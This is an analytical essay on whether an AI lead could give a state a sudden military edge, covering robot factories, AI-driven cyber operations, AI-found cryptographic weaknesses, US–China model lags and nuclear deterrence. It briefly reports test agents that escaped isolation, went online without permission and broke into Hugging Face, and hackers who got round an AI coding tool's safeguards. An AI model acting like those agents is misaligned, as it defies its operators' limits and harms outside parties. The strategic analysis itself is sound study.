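Production would be much less of an obstacle if robots could build factories that built more robots, an idea known as the *industrial explosion*. It resembles recursive self-improvement, except that it increases the capacity to make physical things. As *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* notes, Aschenbrenner suggests that robot factories could make thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

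The research organisation Forethought has proposed one way this could happen. At first, AI would direct human workers and make them more productive. Robots would then replace the workers. Forethought estimates that fully automated factories using today's physical technology could double in number about once a year. Much later, microscopic machines might copy themselves within days or weeks. No such machines exist, so that estimate relies partly on comparisons with living things.

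Even if this is right, industry would at first grow much more slowly than software could. Factories that doubled every year would grow about 2.7-fold in 17 months, compared with Chan and colleagues' 500-fold gain in software efficiency. If a country started with one interceptor for each enemy missile and its output grew at the same rate as its industry, it would need ten years to reach a thousand interceptors per missile. It could get there sooner by switching civilian factories to making weapons, as countries have done in major wars.

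The doublings also cannot start until people have built enough robots and factories by ordinary methods. According to Stanley, the Pentagon has typically had to wait three to five years for new computing infrastructure. An industrial explosion could give a country an enormous military advantage within a decade or so of starting, but it is a much weaker reason to expect such an advantage within months of an AI breakthrough.

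### The decisions between an idea and its use

Fearon doubts that superhuman intelligence would remove the main delays. Even if AI worked out how to make swarms of drones fight extremely well, somebody would still have to set up factories and production lines, which involves what he calls "a thousand tiny policy decisions". Turning the drones into something armed forces can use would take thousands more.

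The people who make these decisions often want different things and do not share everything they know. An air force might resist a drone that threatens its pilots' jobs, and a contractor might hide how much a part costs. Fearon compares the difficulty of getting such groups to act together to a law of physics. Economists have proved, for example, that no voting rule can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions in every case, so even a more intelligent AI could not find one that does.

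The former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig takes a similar view of AI in the armed forces. In an interview for Pruet and colleagues' paper, he compared a military that cannot absorb new technology to someone at a feast whose jaw is wired shut.

The early years of Project Maven support both of them, because good models were of little use until the work around them changed. But Fearon's mathematical results show only that no method of group decision is perfect, not that decisions have to be slow. AI could make many small technical choices itself, such as how to lay out a production line. Governments can also overrule objections. Stanley reports that the Pentagon has cut the time to award some contracts from years to as little as 45 days. Ukraine's drone industry shows how much faster a country can move when it is fighting for survival.

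Fearon suggests that the greatest military benefit of advanced AI may go to the country that uses it to make its whole arms industry far more efficient. To do that, a government would have to decide which factories to close, which suppliers to drop and which weapons to stop buying. AI could recommend what to cut, but the government would still have to persuade or overrule the people who stood to lose.

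## Cyber operations and code-breaking

Cyber operations involve far fewer of these decisions, because a cyberweapon is software. Nobody has to build a factory for it or close an old one. Developers can test it within hours on copies of the programs it targets, and a finished tool takes seconds to copy. The ten-year missile programme in the earlier example spent six years on testing and production, the stages that software shortens most. If better AI can give a state new military capabilities within months, it will probably do so first in cyber operations.

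AI has quickly become better at this work. According to Just Security, a website on law and security policy, leading models scored close to zero on expert-level hacking challenges until mid-2025 and 60 per cent by late autumn, as measured by the security firm Irregular. RAND saw a similar change. In an earlier study, AI help made no statistically significant difference to how well people did on hacking tasks, and they almost never solved the harder ones. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre et al., 2026) found that by April 2026 AI had made such skills much more widely available, even to people without special expertise. The tests had no defenders trying to stop the agents, so they are a weak guide to how the agents would do against a well-guarded military network.

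States are already using AI in cyber operations. The think tank CNAS (2026) describes how Chinese hackers got around the safeguards on Anthropic's coding tool and used it against 30 companies and government agencies, with very little human involvement.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its model Mythos Preview from release. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports that the model could find more than ten thousand vulnerabilities in networks believed to be highly secure. A list of flaws is not yet a weapon, since many flaws do little harm and others are in places an attacker can't reach, so the article goes too far in calling the model the most powerful cyberweapon in history. But the US government clearly saw military value in Anthropic's models. In June, news reports described about half a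 dozen Anthropic engineers working on offensive operations inside the National Security Agency (NSA), the American code-breaking and electronic spying agency. The same month, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two newest models.

Finding flaws helps defenders only if they can fix them in time. RAND's *Tipping the Cyber Balance* (2026) warns that attackers are exploiting weaknesses in critical infrastructure faster than defenders can address them, and that AI is speeding this up. Much of the world's software also depends on small teams or volunteers who cannot suddenly do ten times as much work.

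The software flaws that matter most to a state are those it has found and kept secret. Companies cannot fix these flaws until they find them too, and outsiders cannot count them.

### The cryptography findings of late 2026

AI has also begun to find weaknesses in the mathematics that protects data. Secure connections between computers usually rely on a problem that nobody knows how to solve quickly. The two most common systems are RSA, based on the difficulty of factoring very large numbers, and elliptic-curve cryptography. A large enough quantum computer could break both, so the American standards agency, NIST, has approved post-quantum replacements. The main ones rely on problems about lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

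In November and December 2026, AI companies announced two separate sets of results:

| | Lattice results | Undisclosed findings |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 30 November, in four papers | 2 and 5 December, without technical details |
| Found by | An internal model at Anthropic | Unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI, separately |
| What they concern | Some lattice problems | Some cryptography now in use |
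| Effect on the post-quantum standards | Not broken, but the attack may improve | None |

One of the four lattice papers describes a new attack, and the other three support the security of some lattice systems. The attack needs a quantum computer far beyond any that exists. A panel of outside cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, concluded that the attack does not break the American standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports Anthropic's view that the results had no practical consequences for today's security but did "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices".

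On 2 December, ONCD, NSA and CISA, the US agencies responsible for cyber policy, code-breaking and civilian cyber defence, announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography already in use, though the details are not public. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA urged operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography at once. Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* quotes Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptography researcher, as saying that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare".

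Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) gave a few more details in a joint statement. Each company had found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, have always existed, and are unrelated to the lattice papers. Both companies now plan to switch their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, instead of taking several years.

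British officials also confirmed an undisclosed discovery and saw "no immediate threat", according to a news report quoted in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026). NIST reaffirmed its confidence in the post-quantum standards on 3 December. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026), the privacy researcher Soghoian points out that NIST seems to have been referring only to Anthropic's published work, which leaves the private disclosures unexplained.

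The companies and governments have kept secret which algorithms are weak, how the attacks work and exactly when the models found them. The NSA told operators to remove several methods that it does not approve for government use, and the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the list that somebody may have found a way to attack 256-bit elliptic curves with ordinary computers. The security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a source he trusts that one such curve, P-256, was "broken". Matthew Prince, whose company Cloudflare received a briefing, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. Nobody with official knowledge has publicly confirmed any of these details.

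Cryptographers can call a system "broken" even when attacking it is still impractical. With ordinary computers, the best publicly known attack on the elliptic curve P-256 takes about 2^128 steps. A machine doing a billion billion steps a second would need about 11 trillion years. If a new method cut the number of steps to 2^100, cryptographers would call the curve broken, but the same machine would still need about 40,000 years. At 2^80 steps, it would need two weeks.

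In that last case, a spy agency with one such machine could break about 26 keys a year. This would not threaten ordinary people's bank accounts, but it could be very valuable against a few foreign ministries or generals. An official denial of an "immediate and widespread" threat could be true even if such an attack were under way, but the denial is not evidence of one.

### Did the findings give the United States new power?

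The public evidence does not show a sudden jump in American power. The attacks may still be impractical, or the NSA, which employs many mathematicians, may already have known about the weaknesses. If it did, AI would mainly have spread the NSA's secret to private companies. As Soghoian notes, only people with access to classified information can tell whether the NSA knew.

Even if the weaknesses were new and usable, the United States might not have them to itself for long. Two companies independently found weaknesses within months, which suggests that such discoveries are not especially hard to repeat once models are good enough. Anthropic and OpenAI themselves warn that "American labs are not the only research labs".

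The government also gave up some of its possible advantage by warning the world to change its cryptography, when it could have said nothing and read other countries' messages. Its list of methods to remove gave experts a clue about where to look. The American government has a formal procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for deciding whether to reveal a flaw or keep it for spying. Revealing a flaw helps rivals, but keeping it secret leaves American banks, hospitals and armed forces exposed too, because they often use the same cryptography as everyone else.

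The NSA is considering sweeping restrictions on AI companies' cryptography research, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Researchers might need security clearances, and the NSA might get a first look at what they find. That could give the agency weeks or months in which few others knew about a weakness. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused such work. Soghoian describes the pause as a shutdown that the NSA imposed. A critic quoted in Constantin's headline objects that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argues that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

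A code-break can stay useful for longer than most software flaws because it also works on old messages. The NSA warns that adversaries are already storing encrypted data, hoping to read it later. A new algorithm protects only what people send after they adopt it, and adoption will take years. An executive order from June 2026 requires the most important systems to replace their methods of exchanging keys by 2030 and their digital signatures by 2031, and gives federal agencies until 2035 to finish. A weakness found in 2026 could therefore stay useful against slow adopters for almost a decade.

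Reading a rival's messages is not enough to defeat it. Allied code-breakers read many German messages in the Second World War, but Allied armies still had to defeat Germany's forces. Breaking digital signatures could be more directly dangerous, because computers use them to check that a software update comes from its maker.

Leaders might act on an exaggerated idea of such an advantage. In RAND's Day After AGI exercises, which test how people might respond to AI crises, participants discuss a scenario with a simulated national security adviser and recommend what the United States should do. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that in one scenario, participants gave more aggressive advice because of a belief that the first country to get AGI would gain a large advantage. A rival that hears of a secret American code-break could easily make a similar assumption, since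 it cannot check how practical the attack is.

### From a flaw to a lasting effect

Writers have called cyberweapons strategic for decades, but states have almost always used them for limited purposes. *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (Sulmeyer, RAND, July 2026) gives three reasons. Attackers have struggled to predict what their operations would do, complicated secrecy rules have hindered them, and they have had too few experts to carry out sophisticated attacks on a large scale. Sulmeyer expects AI to make cyberattacks much more useful strategically, mainly by easing the shortage of experts.

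This is plausible because AI can supply thousands of skilled workers at once. But even with enough experts, an attacker has to get into the right network, and the most sensitive military networks are often cut off from the internet. Exploiting access can also take a long time. In the breach of the US Office of Personnel Management that came to light in 2015, Chinese intelligence spent months inside federal networks copying the security clearance files of millions of people. AI agents could do this sort of work in many networks at the same time.

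*Reliability* is harder to achieve. A general planning to send aircraft over a border needs to know that a cyberattack will have disabled the enemy's radar before they arrive. The attacker may have tested the tool on a copy of the radar's software, but the real system could have different settings or a backup the attacker didn't know about. Better AI could make the copies more accurate if spies supplied the missing details.

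AI agents may also do things their users do not intend. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI gave cyber tests to about 1,200 internal agents that were supposed to work in isolation. The agents communicated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The agents showed impressive hacking skill, but a military commander would not want a weapon that chose its own targets during a nuclear crisis.

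The attacker also needs *concealment*, because a defender who finds an intruder can usually remove it. According to CNAS, Anthropic caught the Chinese campaign only because the hackers were using Anthropic's service. A state that ran its own model would avoid that risk, and the US government has no systematic way to tell whether an attack used new AI capabilities. But a larger campaign gives defenders more chances to detect it. If an attacker has a 1 per cent chance of being caught in each network, and the chances are independent, it has a 63 per cent chance of being caught at least once in 100 networks. One discovery could help defenders find the same tools in the other networks.

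*Timing* makes this harder still, because an attacker has to keep its access until a crisis comes, and an ordinary software update may remove it first. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes an exercise about such a crisis, which the think tank held with members of Congress in July 2026. The members played Washington and an AI agent played Beijing, using Chinese doctrine and records of more than 150 Chinese cyber operations. In the scenario, set in 2027, Chinese forces had effectively quarantined Taiwan, and American intelligence saw signs that China was preparing cyberattacks. In a crisis like this, even a short disruption might matter if it delayed American forces while China changed the situation on the ground.

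Unless other forces exploit it, a disruption matters only until the defender recovers. *The End of the Gray Zone?* (Bahrami, Chang et al., 2026) notes that the effects of past cyberattacks were often temporary and reversible, but suggests that AI-run campaigns might outpace the defender's recovery. Suppose a port takes three days to restore its systems after each attack. If the attacker needs 30 days to prepare the next one, the port is closed about a tenth of the time. If AI cuts the preparation to three days, the port never properly reopens. But if AI also helps the port recover in three hours, it is closed only about 4 per cent of the time. Resilience is one of four uses of AI that RAND recommends to the US military in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026), along with mass, deception and letting junior commanders make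 more decisions.

To cripple a whole country for weeks, an attacker would have to solve all these problems in many places at once. Sabotaging a rival's AI project would require much less, since it might involve only a few data centres, while an attack on nuclear command systems would have to work almost perfectly the first time.

### Attack, defence and slow patching

A model that can find software flaws can help both attackers and defenders. CSET's *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) collects arguments that cyberspace favours one side or the other, and considers how different levels of AI progress would affect each argument. It concludes that there is no single answer to which side AI would favour. Chan and colleagues expect that in largely digital fields, threats and defences could both move at AI speed and keep pace with each other. They also think a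 state might turn a modest lead in cyberspace into a decisive one. Both could happen if defences catch up only after the leader has had a chance to attack.

Defenders have some lasting advantages. They can read their own code, and a single fix can protect every user who installs it. If AI checked all new software before release, attackers would have far fewer flaws to find. But many successful attacks exploit simpler mistakes. The RAND commentary on the cyber balance cites a damaging attack that began at a remote access portal without multifactor authentication. Somebody still has to correct such a mistake, even though AI can point it out in seconds.

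Slow patching leaves systems temporarily open to attack. Suppose a software company takes 30 days to fix a flaw, and power stations take up to another 90 days to install the fix because they can't shut down at any time. The power stations are exposed for up to 120 days. If AI writes the fix in a day, they are still exposed for up to 91 days. Faster AI therefore helps attackers immediately, while defenders get much of the benefit only when they can also test and install fixes faster.

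Withholding a model like Mythos Preview can give defenders time to do this. A 120-day window closes before rivals can use a similar model if they need 11 months to develop one, but not if they need only two. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* reports that, according to most assessments, China is either slightly less than a year behind in these capabilities or already has them.

A government that wanted to attack would instead use its lead in AI to find flaws in its rival's systems and keep them secret. The rival could not fix the flaws until its own people or AI found them, so the attacker's opportunity would last about as long as its lead. But if the attacker's own systems had the same flaws, it would have to leave those systems exposed or find a way to protect them without revealing the flaws.

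Such an advantage is also easy to lose. A state that shows what a cyberweapon can do helps its rival to block it, whereas a state can display a missile openly and deter an enemy for decades without launching it. Two of the propositions about cyber conflict in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) are that superiority is fleeting and that advantage comes from using capabilities rather than possessing them. If both are right, a state with a sudden lead in cyberspace has a reason to use it quickly.

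Weak cryptography takes longer to fix than ordinary software, because both ends of a connection have to support the new method and some equipment needs new hardware. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, argues that the best measure of readiness is how easily an organisation can swap one algorithm for another, since researchers expect attacks to keep improving. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, found that experts favoured moving quickly even though they saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. Soghoian worries that organisations could shut down important systems themselves if they replace their cryptography in a panic, without enough testing.

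## Whether the leader would stay ahead

A state that gets ahead in AI can exploit its lead only until its rivals catch up. How much it could do in that time depends on how much more capable its AI is, as well as how many months ahead it is. If AI progress accelerates, a six-month lead can become an enormous gap in capability.

### From months to capability

When AI improves at a steady percentage rate, a lead in time gives a lead in capability of:

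ratio = e^(gm)

- m is the lead in months.
- g is the growth rate per month.
- e is a mathematical constant, about 2.718.
- The ratio is the leader's capability divided by the follower's. Here it means how much work each gets out of the same chips.

If efficiency triples every year, g is about 0.092, and a state that is six months ahead gets 1.7 times as much work out of its chips as its rival. If the leader's progress then becomes ten times as fast, and the follower's does the same six months later, the ratio rises from 1.7 to 243, because the leader makes five years' progress at the old pace in those six months. The ratio then stays at 243 because both sides are improving equally fast.

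In a self-improvement loop, the growth rate may change. Suppose the follower has the same chips and runs the same loop but starts six months later, so it is always six months behind. The table shows the leader's efficiency as a multiple of the follower's, assuming efficiency at first triples every year, where r is the returns to research effort.

| Time since the leader started | Progress speeds up (r = 1.5) | Progress is steady (r = 1) | Progress slows (r = 0.8) |
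|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 1.7 times | 1.7 times |
| 1 year | 2.1 times | 1.7 times | 1.6 times |
| 1.5 years | 2.8 times | 1.7 times | 1.5 times |
| 2 years | 4.8 times | 1.7 times | 1.4 times |
| 2.5 years | 32 times | 1.7 times | 1.4 times |

Even a widening gap closes if the leader reaches a limit and the follower catches up. Suppose software can never become more than 500 times as efficient as it was at the start. With r at 1.5, the leader's software reaches that limit after about 2.4 years, when it is 15 times as efficient as the follower's. The follower's software reaches the same limit six months later, which closes the gap.

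Some people expect the first state or company with superintelligence to dominate all the others. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, they believe any gap can only grow once AI automates AI research. An Anthropic pitch deck similarly predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for competitors to catch up. The table supports the idea of a growing gap only where progress keeps accelerating, and it assumes the follower cannot copy the leader.

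In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) accept that a small lead could compound into a much larger one, but point out that rivals might expect even a large lead to be temporary. Oscar Delaney adds in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that the race has no finishing line, so reaching superintelligence a week before China would not make the United States supreme if Chinese AI always remained nearly as good.

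### Could a lead of months be decisive?

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War as his main historical example of what a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology can do. In a 100-hour ground war, the American-led coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq lost more than 3,000. He expects superintelligence to fit a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the coalition's. He thinks a lead of months might be decisive if AI improved fast enough.

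At ten times the old pace, a lead of two to three years equals 20 to 30 years of ordinary progress, but a one-year lead equals only ten years and a six-month lead only five. For a six-month lead to match even the lower end of his Gulf War comparison, military technology would have to advance 40 times as fast as it used to, and for a three-month lead, 80 times as fast. AI software might improve that quickly for a while, but the coalition won with tanks, aircraft and trained crews that had taken years to build and train. Iraq's forces were also badly led, so better technology was only part of the reason for its defeat.

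Aschenbrenner's argument that months could be enough relies less on this comparison than on what the first superintelligent systems could do before anyone had deployed them widely. His examples include hacking that shuts down a rival's armed forces and small drone swarms that threaten its leaders. Hacking is the most likely of these to arrive within months, but its effects might not last long enough to matter.

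The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* takes the opposite view, that a lead of a few months means almost nothing militarily because armed forces take years to absorb AI. That doesn't follow if both sides are equally slow. If each needs 36 months to field a new system, a state six months ahead in AI still fields it six months earlier. But slow fielding makes a short lead easy to lose. If the rival needs only 30 months, both sides field the system at the same time.

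### How far behind the followers are

The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026, according to Epoch AI. The average lag had been about three months in October 2025. Many of the best open models are Chinese, but some Chinese companies keep their strongest models closed, so China's lag can differ from that of open models. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

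Two government bodies have run their own tests. CAISI (2026), the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. Britain's AI Security Institute compared open and closed models at hacking in UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open models, general ability | 4 months |
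| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese models, general ability | 7 months on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general ability | 8 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Open models, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open models, hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The measured lag depends heavily on the choice of tests. DeepSeek's model was about two months behind on the tests the company chose to report, but eight months behind on CAISI's tests, some of which are secret. On a mathematics test it scored 97 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100, but on a secret programming test it scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. *How far behind are open models* found the same pattern across 17 benchmarks, with a lag of four to six months on public ones and eight to ten on private ones. Companies can train their models to do well on tests they have seen.

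Percentage gaps are an even poorer guide to how far ahead the leader is. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports a performance gap of around 3 per cent, the lowest on record. But on a test easy enough for every leading model to score above 90 per cent, the gap will be small even if one model can do much harder work than the others.

Open models also seem to fall further behind on long tasks. UK AISI found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 did about as well on short hacking tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it ran fewer such tests.

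All these figures measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. A rival government might care more about how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous commentator scaling01 (2026), estimates both. It estimates that Kimi K3, a Chinese model announced in July 2026, matched American models from about five months earlier. It also forecasts that, if current trends continue, the two fastest-improving Chinese companies will match Anthropic's Mythos Preview almost nine months after its announcement, with a range of about six and a half to twelve and a half months.

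The best score on Epoch AI's index has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as it did before, so a seven-month lag now represents nearly twice as large a difference in score.

The true gap may be even larger, because outsiders can compare only the models they can use. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview six weeks before the company announced it, and most outsiders could not use it even then. If American companies finish their models four months before release and Chinese companies finish theirs one month before, a five-month lag between released models would mean a real lag of eight months. Outsiders don't know the actual figures, and Chinese companies may be holding back strong models too.

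### What helps a follower catch up

A follower can learn from the leader's published research, and even when the leader keeps the details secret, its results show which goals are achievable. The follower can also steal ideas. Aschenbrenner thinks a spy could explain the most important methods behind a leading model in an hour-long call. Chinese companies already know how to train large models, so a stolen method would probably help them much sooner than stolen designs for stealth aircraft helped China's air force.

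Stealing the leader's model weights would close the gap at once, though perhaps not for long. If AI is advancing at ten times its old pace, a model stolen six weeks ago is behind by more than a year of progress at the old pace. The thief would have to keep stealing newer models or use the stolen one to start its own self-improvement loop. Aschenbrenner warns that a thief willing to take more risks might then get through an intelligence explosion faster than the state it stole from.

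*Distillation* is a way to copy some of a model's abilities without stealing the model itself. A company collects a stronger model's answers and trains its own model to imitate them. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, cites a Stanford project from 2023 that spent about $600 using this method to teach a small model to follow instructions. He considers distillation a major reason Chinese models have come closer to American ones despite restrictions on chip exports. Anthropic has traced several distillation campaigns to Chinese companies, but scaling01 points out that nobody knows how much the companies gained from them.

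Distillation requires access to the stronger model's answers, so rivals cannot distill a model that the leader keeps to itself. If the most important improvements happen inside one company within months, its rivals may have nothing to imitate until the fastest part is over. The small lags measured so far come from a period when companies sold access to most of their best models, so they may be a poor guide to the lag during a secret intelligence explosion.

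China also has many companies that could catch up. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts the three American companies competing for first place with dozens of Chinese companies that build competitive models. One of them, the food-delivery company Meituan, trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips. If one company's approach fails, another's may succeed. But dividing the country's chips among dozens of companies leaves fewer for each, which would be a disadvantage in a race that depends on very large training runs.

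### What keeps the leader ahead

Chips are the main American advantage. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. In 2024, Aschenbrenner estimated that Nvidia's AI chips gave two to three times as much performance for the money as Chinese ones. He thought China could afford to make up the difference by buying more Chinese chips, if its factories could produce enough.

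China is better placed than the United States on electricity supply. In the decade before Aschenbrenner wrote, China added about as much generating capacity as the United States had in total, while American capacity barely grew. A country with plenty of power can use less efficient chips and run more of them. If the United States cannot connect new data centres to the grid quickly enough, its lead in chips will give it less of an advantage.

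Delaney suggests that a state with a large enough lead in AI could also use it to hold back its rivals' AI development, for example by hacking the computers they train on. A modest lead could then last much longer than in the table, because the follower would no longer be running the same loop on the same schedule. But sabotaging dozens of companies would be harder than sabotaging one, and the rivals could threaten the leader's data centres in return.

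A leader might instead slow itself down. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to have a long enough lead to delay its own progress if necessary, perhaps by six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion, to make sure its AI is safe. If its rival kept going, a six-month delay would reduce a two-year lead to 18 months, but it would leave a country that started two months ahead four months behind. A state with a short lead therefore has a strong reason not to delay, even if it is worried about its own AI.

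### Equal models, unequal computing

A state with a model as good as its rival's can still be much weaker if it has far fewer chips to run it on. Suppose two states have the same model, but one can run a million copies and the other only 100,000. The first state can search ten times as much code for flaws, or test ten times as many weapon designs in simulation. If its chips are also newer, each copy may work faster.

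The difference matters even more in a self-improvement loop. In the simplest version of the growth equation, where doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress, a follower with half the chips takes twice as long to reach every level of efficiency. With r at 1.5, the leader needs 2.4 years for a 500-fold gain in efficiency and the follower needs 4.8. If the follower stole the leader's model at the start, it would draw level but immediately begin to fall behind again, because it would still have half the chips.

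More efficient software can partly make up for having fewer chips. UK AISI estimated that running GLM-5.2 through one simulated network attack cost $46, compared with about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5, which got about as far. The estimates use advertised prices, which may not reflect how much computing each model used.

For some tasks, extra copies also stop being useful at some point. If 50,000 copies are enough to find every serious flaw in a country's military networks, a state that can run 100,000 may be able to defend itself against a rival with a million. The state with fewer copies would be at a greater disadvantage in tasks where more computing always helps, such as searching for new materials.

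A country's armed forces may also have fewer chips available than its total stock suggests, because most of the chips are already in use. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that demand for AI output is growing about tenfold a year, while supply is growing only three- to fourfold. To run a million copies of an AI for military work, a government might have to take chips from businesses that depend on them.

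## Whether a sudden advance could defeat nuclear retaliation

A state with much better AI than its rival, and far more chips to run it on, might still be unable to conquer that rival if the rival could destroy some of its cities. In his chapter in Kreps and colleagues, Fearon gives the example of North Korea. Its economy is tiny, and its population is less than half of South Korea's and 2 per cent of China's. Before nuclear weapons existed, a determined great power could have overrun such a country unless another great power defended it. Today an invader would risk losing cities. The United States has thousands more warheads than North Korea, yet it has not been able to make the country give up its weapons.

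Nuclear weapons have this effect because a state can use them against an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A confrontation between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weak government fighting for its survival may accept more risk than a strong one that only wants to remove it.

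Faster economic growth from AI would not obviously change this. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace pointed out on the 80,000 Hours podcast in March 2026 that the United States and South Korea together already have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic output, but still have little ability to coerce it on matters it cares about.

Nuclear weapons protect only what a state would plausibly risk nuclear war to defend. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) notes that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine. Goldstein and Salib expect the winner of an AI race to get much better at winning proxy wars, even if its rivals keep their arsenals. If the United States lost the race, it could still defend its own territory, but perhaps not its position in the South China Sea.

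To escape retaliation altogether, an attacker would have to destroy the rival's weapons, stop the order to launch them, or shoot down the missiles. Missiles in silos are the easiest to find because silos never move. However, many nuclear states plan to *launch on warning*, firing their missiles after sensors detect an attack but before any warhead lands. An attacker would therefore have to reach the silos within minutes or confuse the warning system. Submarines and mobile launchers are much harder to find than silos.

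### Finding submarines

Submarines are hard to find because the ocean is enormous and seawater blocks radar and most other electromagnetic signals. Searchers rely mainly on sound, but modern submarines are so quiet that they have sometimes collided with one another underwater. According to Winter-Levy, one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing a single submarine could be disastrous for the attacker.

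AI could help detect submarines by combining signals that might mean little separately, such as a faint sound, a small disturbance in the magnetic field and a slight wake on the surface. Better software could extract more information from existing sensors, but covering whole oceans would also take a great deal of new hardware.

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) describes what that hardware might be. Radar satellites would look for wakes, which are visible only in some conditions. Satellites with lasers could detect even a stationary submarine down to about 200 metres, but only in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow each submarine, because one moving at 10 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within about 1,250 square kilometres two hours after a satellite spots it.

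Today's underwater drones have limited endurance and cannot communicate secretly over long distances. Winter-Levy thinks searching even part of the ocean would take an enormous number of them. A country could also hide its submarines by jamming the sensors used to find them or by playing recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. Russian and Chinese submarines generally stay fairly close to home, where their own forces can protect them. Fearon passes on an unusual suggestion to put missile submarines in large lakes such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal.

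Winter-Levy cites a study in which Tom Stefanick predicts that missile submarines will remain reliable for at least another 20 years. Such forecasts depend on how fast science advances. Pruet and colleagues imagine a tenfold speed-up in undersea sensing research, which would compress 20 years of work into two.

### Tracking mobile missiles

Russia and China also carry nuclear missiles on large trucks. Lalwani explains that crews can hide the trucks under bridges, in tunnels or beneath netting, and move them in short bursts. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study. AI could search all of this material for the trucks, which makes it a more immediate threat to them than to submarines.

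An attacker would not have to know a launcher's exact position, because it could bombard the whole area where the launcher might be, as unclassified studies usually assume it would. Suppose a satellite spots a launcher travelling at 60 kilometres an hour, and a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive. If the launcher could drive in any direction, it might be anywhere in an area of about 2,800 square kilometres. If the missile takes only 10 minutes, the area shrinks to about 310 square kilometres, and continuous tracking could shrink it much further.

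The defender has cheap ways to make its launchers harder to find. It can cover roads with netting, dig tunnels and build decoy launchers. Doubling the launchers' speed quadruples the area they could be hiding in. In a crisis, the defender could also shoot down some of the satellites used in the search. Most of these measures do not require AI as good as the attacker's.

They work only if the launchers are out of their garrisons. Pimpale notes in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that Russia and China keep their launchers at known bases in peacetime. Most missile submarines are also in port then, and bombers are on their airfields. A surprise attack then would have to find only a handful of submarines at sea and hit everything else before the defender could react. The same attack would be much harder in a crisis, when forces disperse.

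### Disabling command and control

An attacker might leave the weapons intact and stop anyone from ordering their use. Better AI would probably help soonest with this kind of attack. A cyberattack might disable early-warning systems, block orders or make commanders doubt what their screens show. Pimpale estimates that missiles fired from submarines near the coast could reach inland targets in under 10 minutes, while leaders would need at least 15 to assess the warning and order a response. Even a short disruption could therefore be enough to lose the silos.

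Delaying the response for longer would be difficult. The American command system consists of more than 150 separate systems, according to Lalwani, and some countries have command bunkers up to 700 metres underground. Fearon suggests isolating the most important computers more rigorously from other networks, and protecting radio messages with random codes printed on paper. If the defender found an intruder in these networks, it might also conclude that a nuclear attack was coming.

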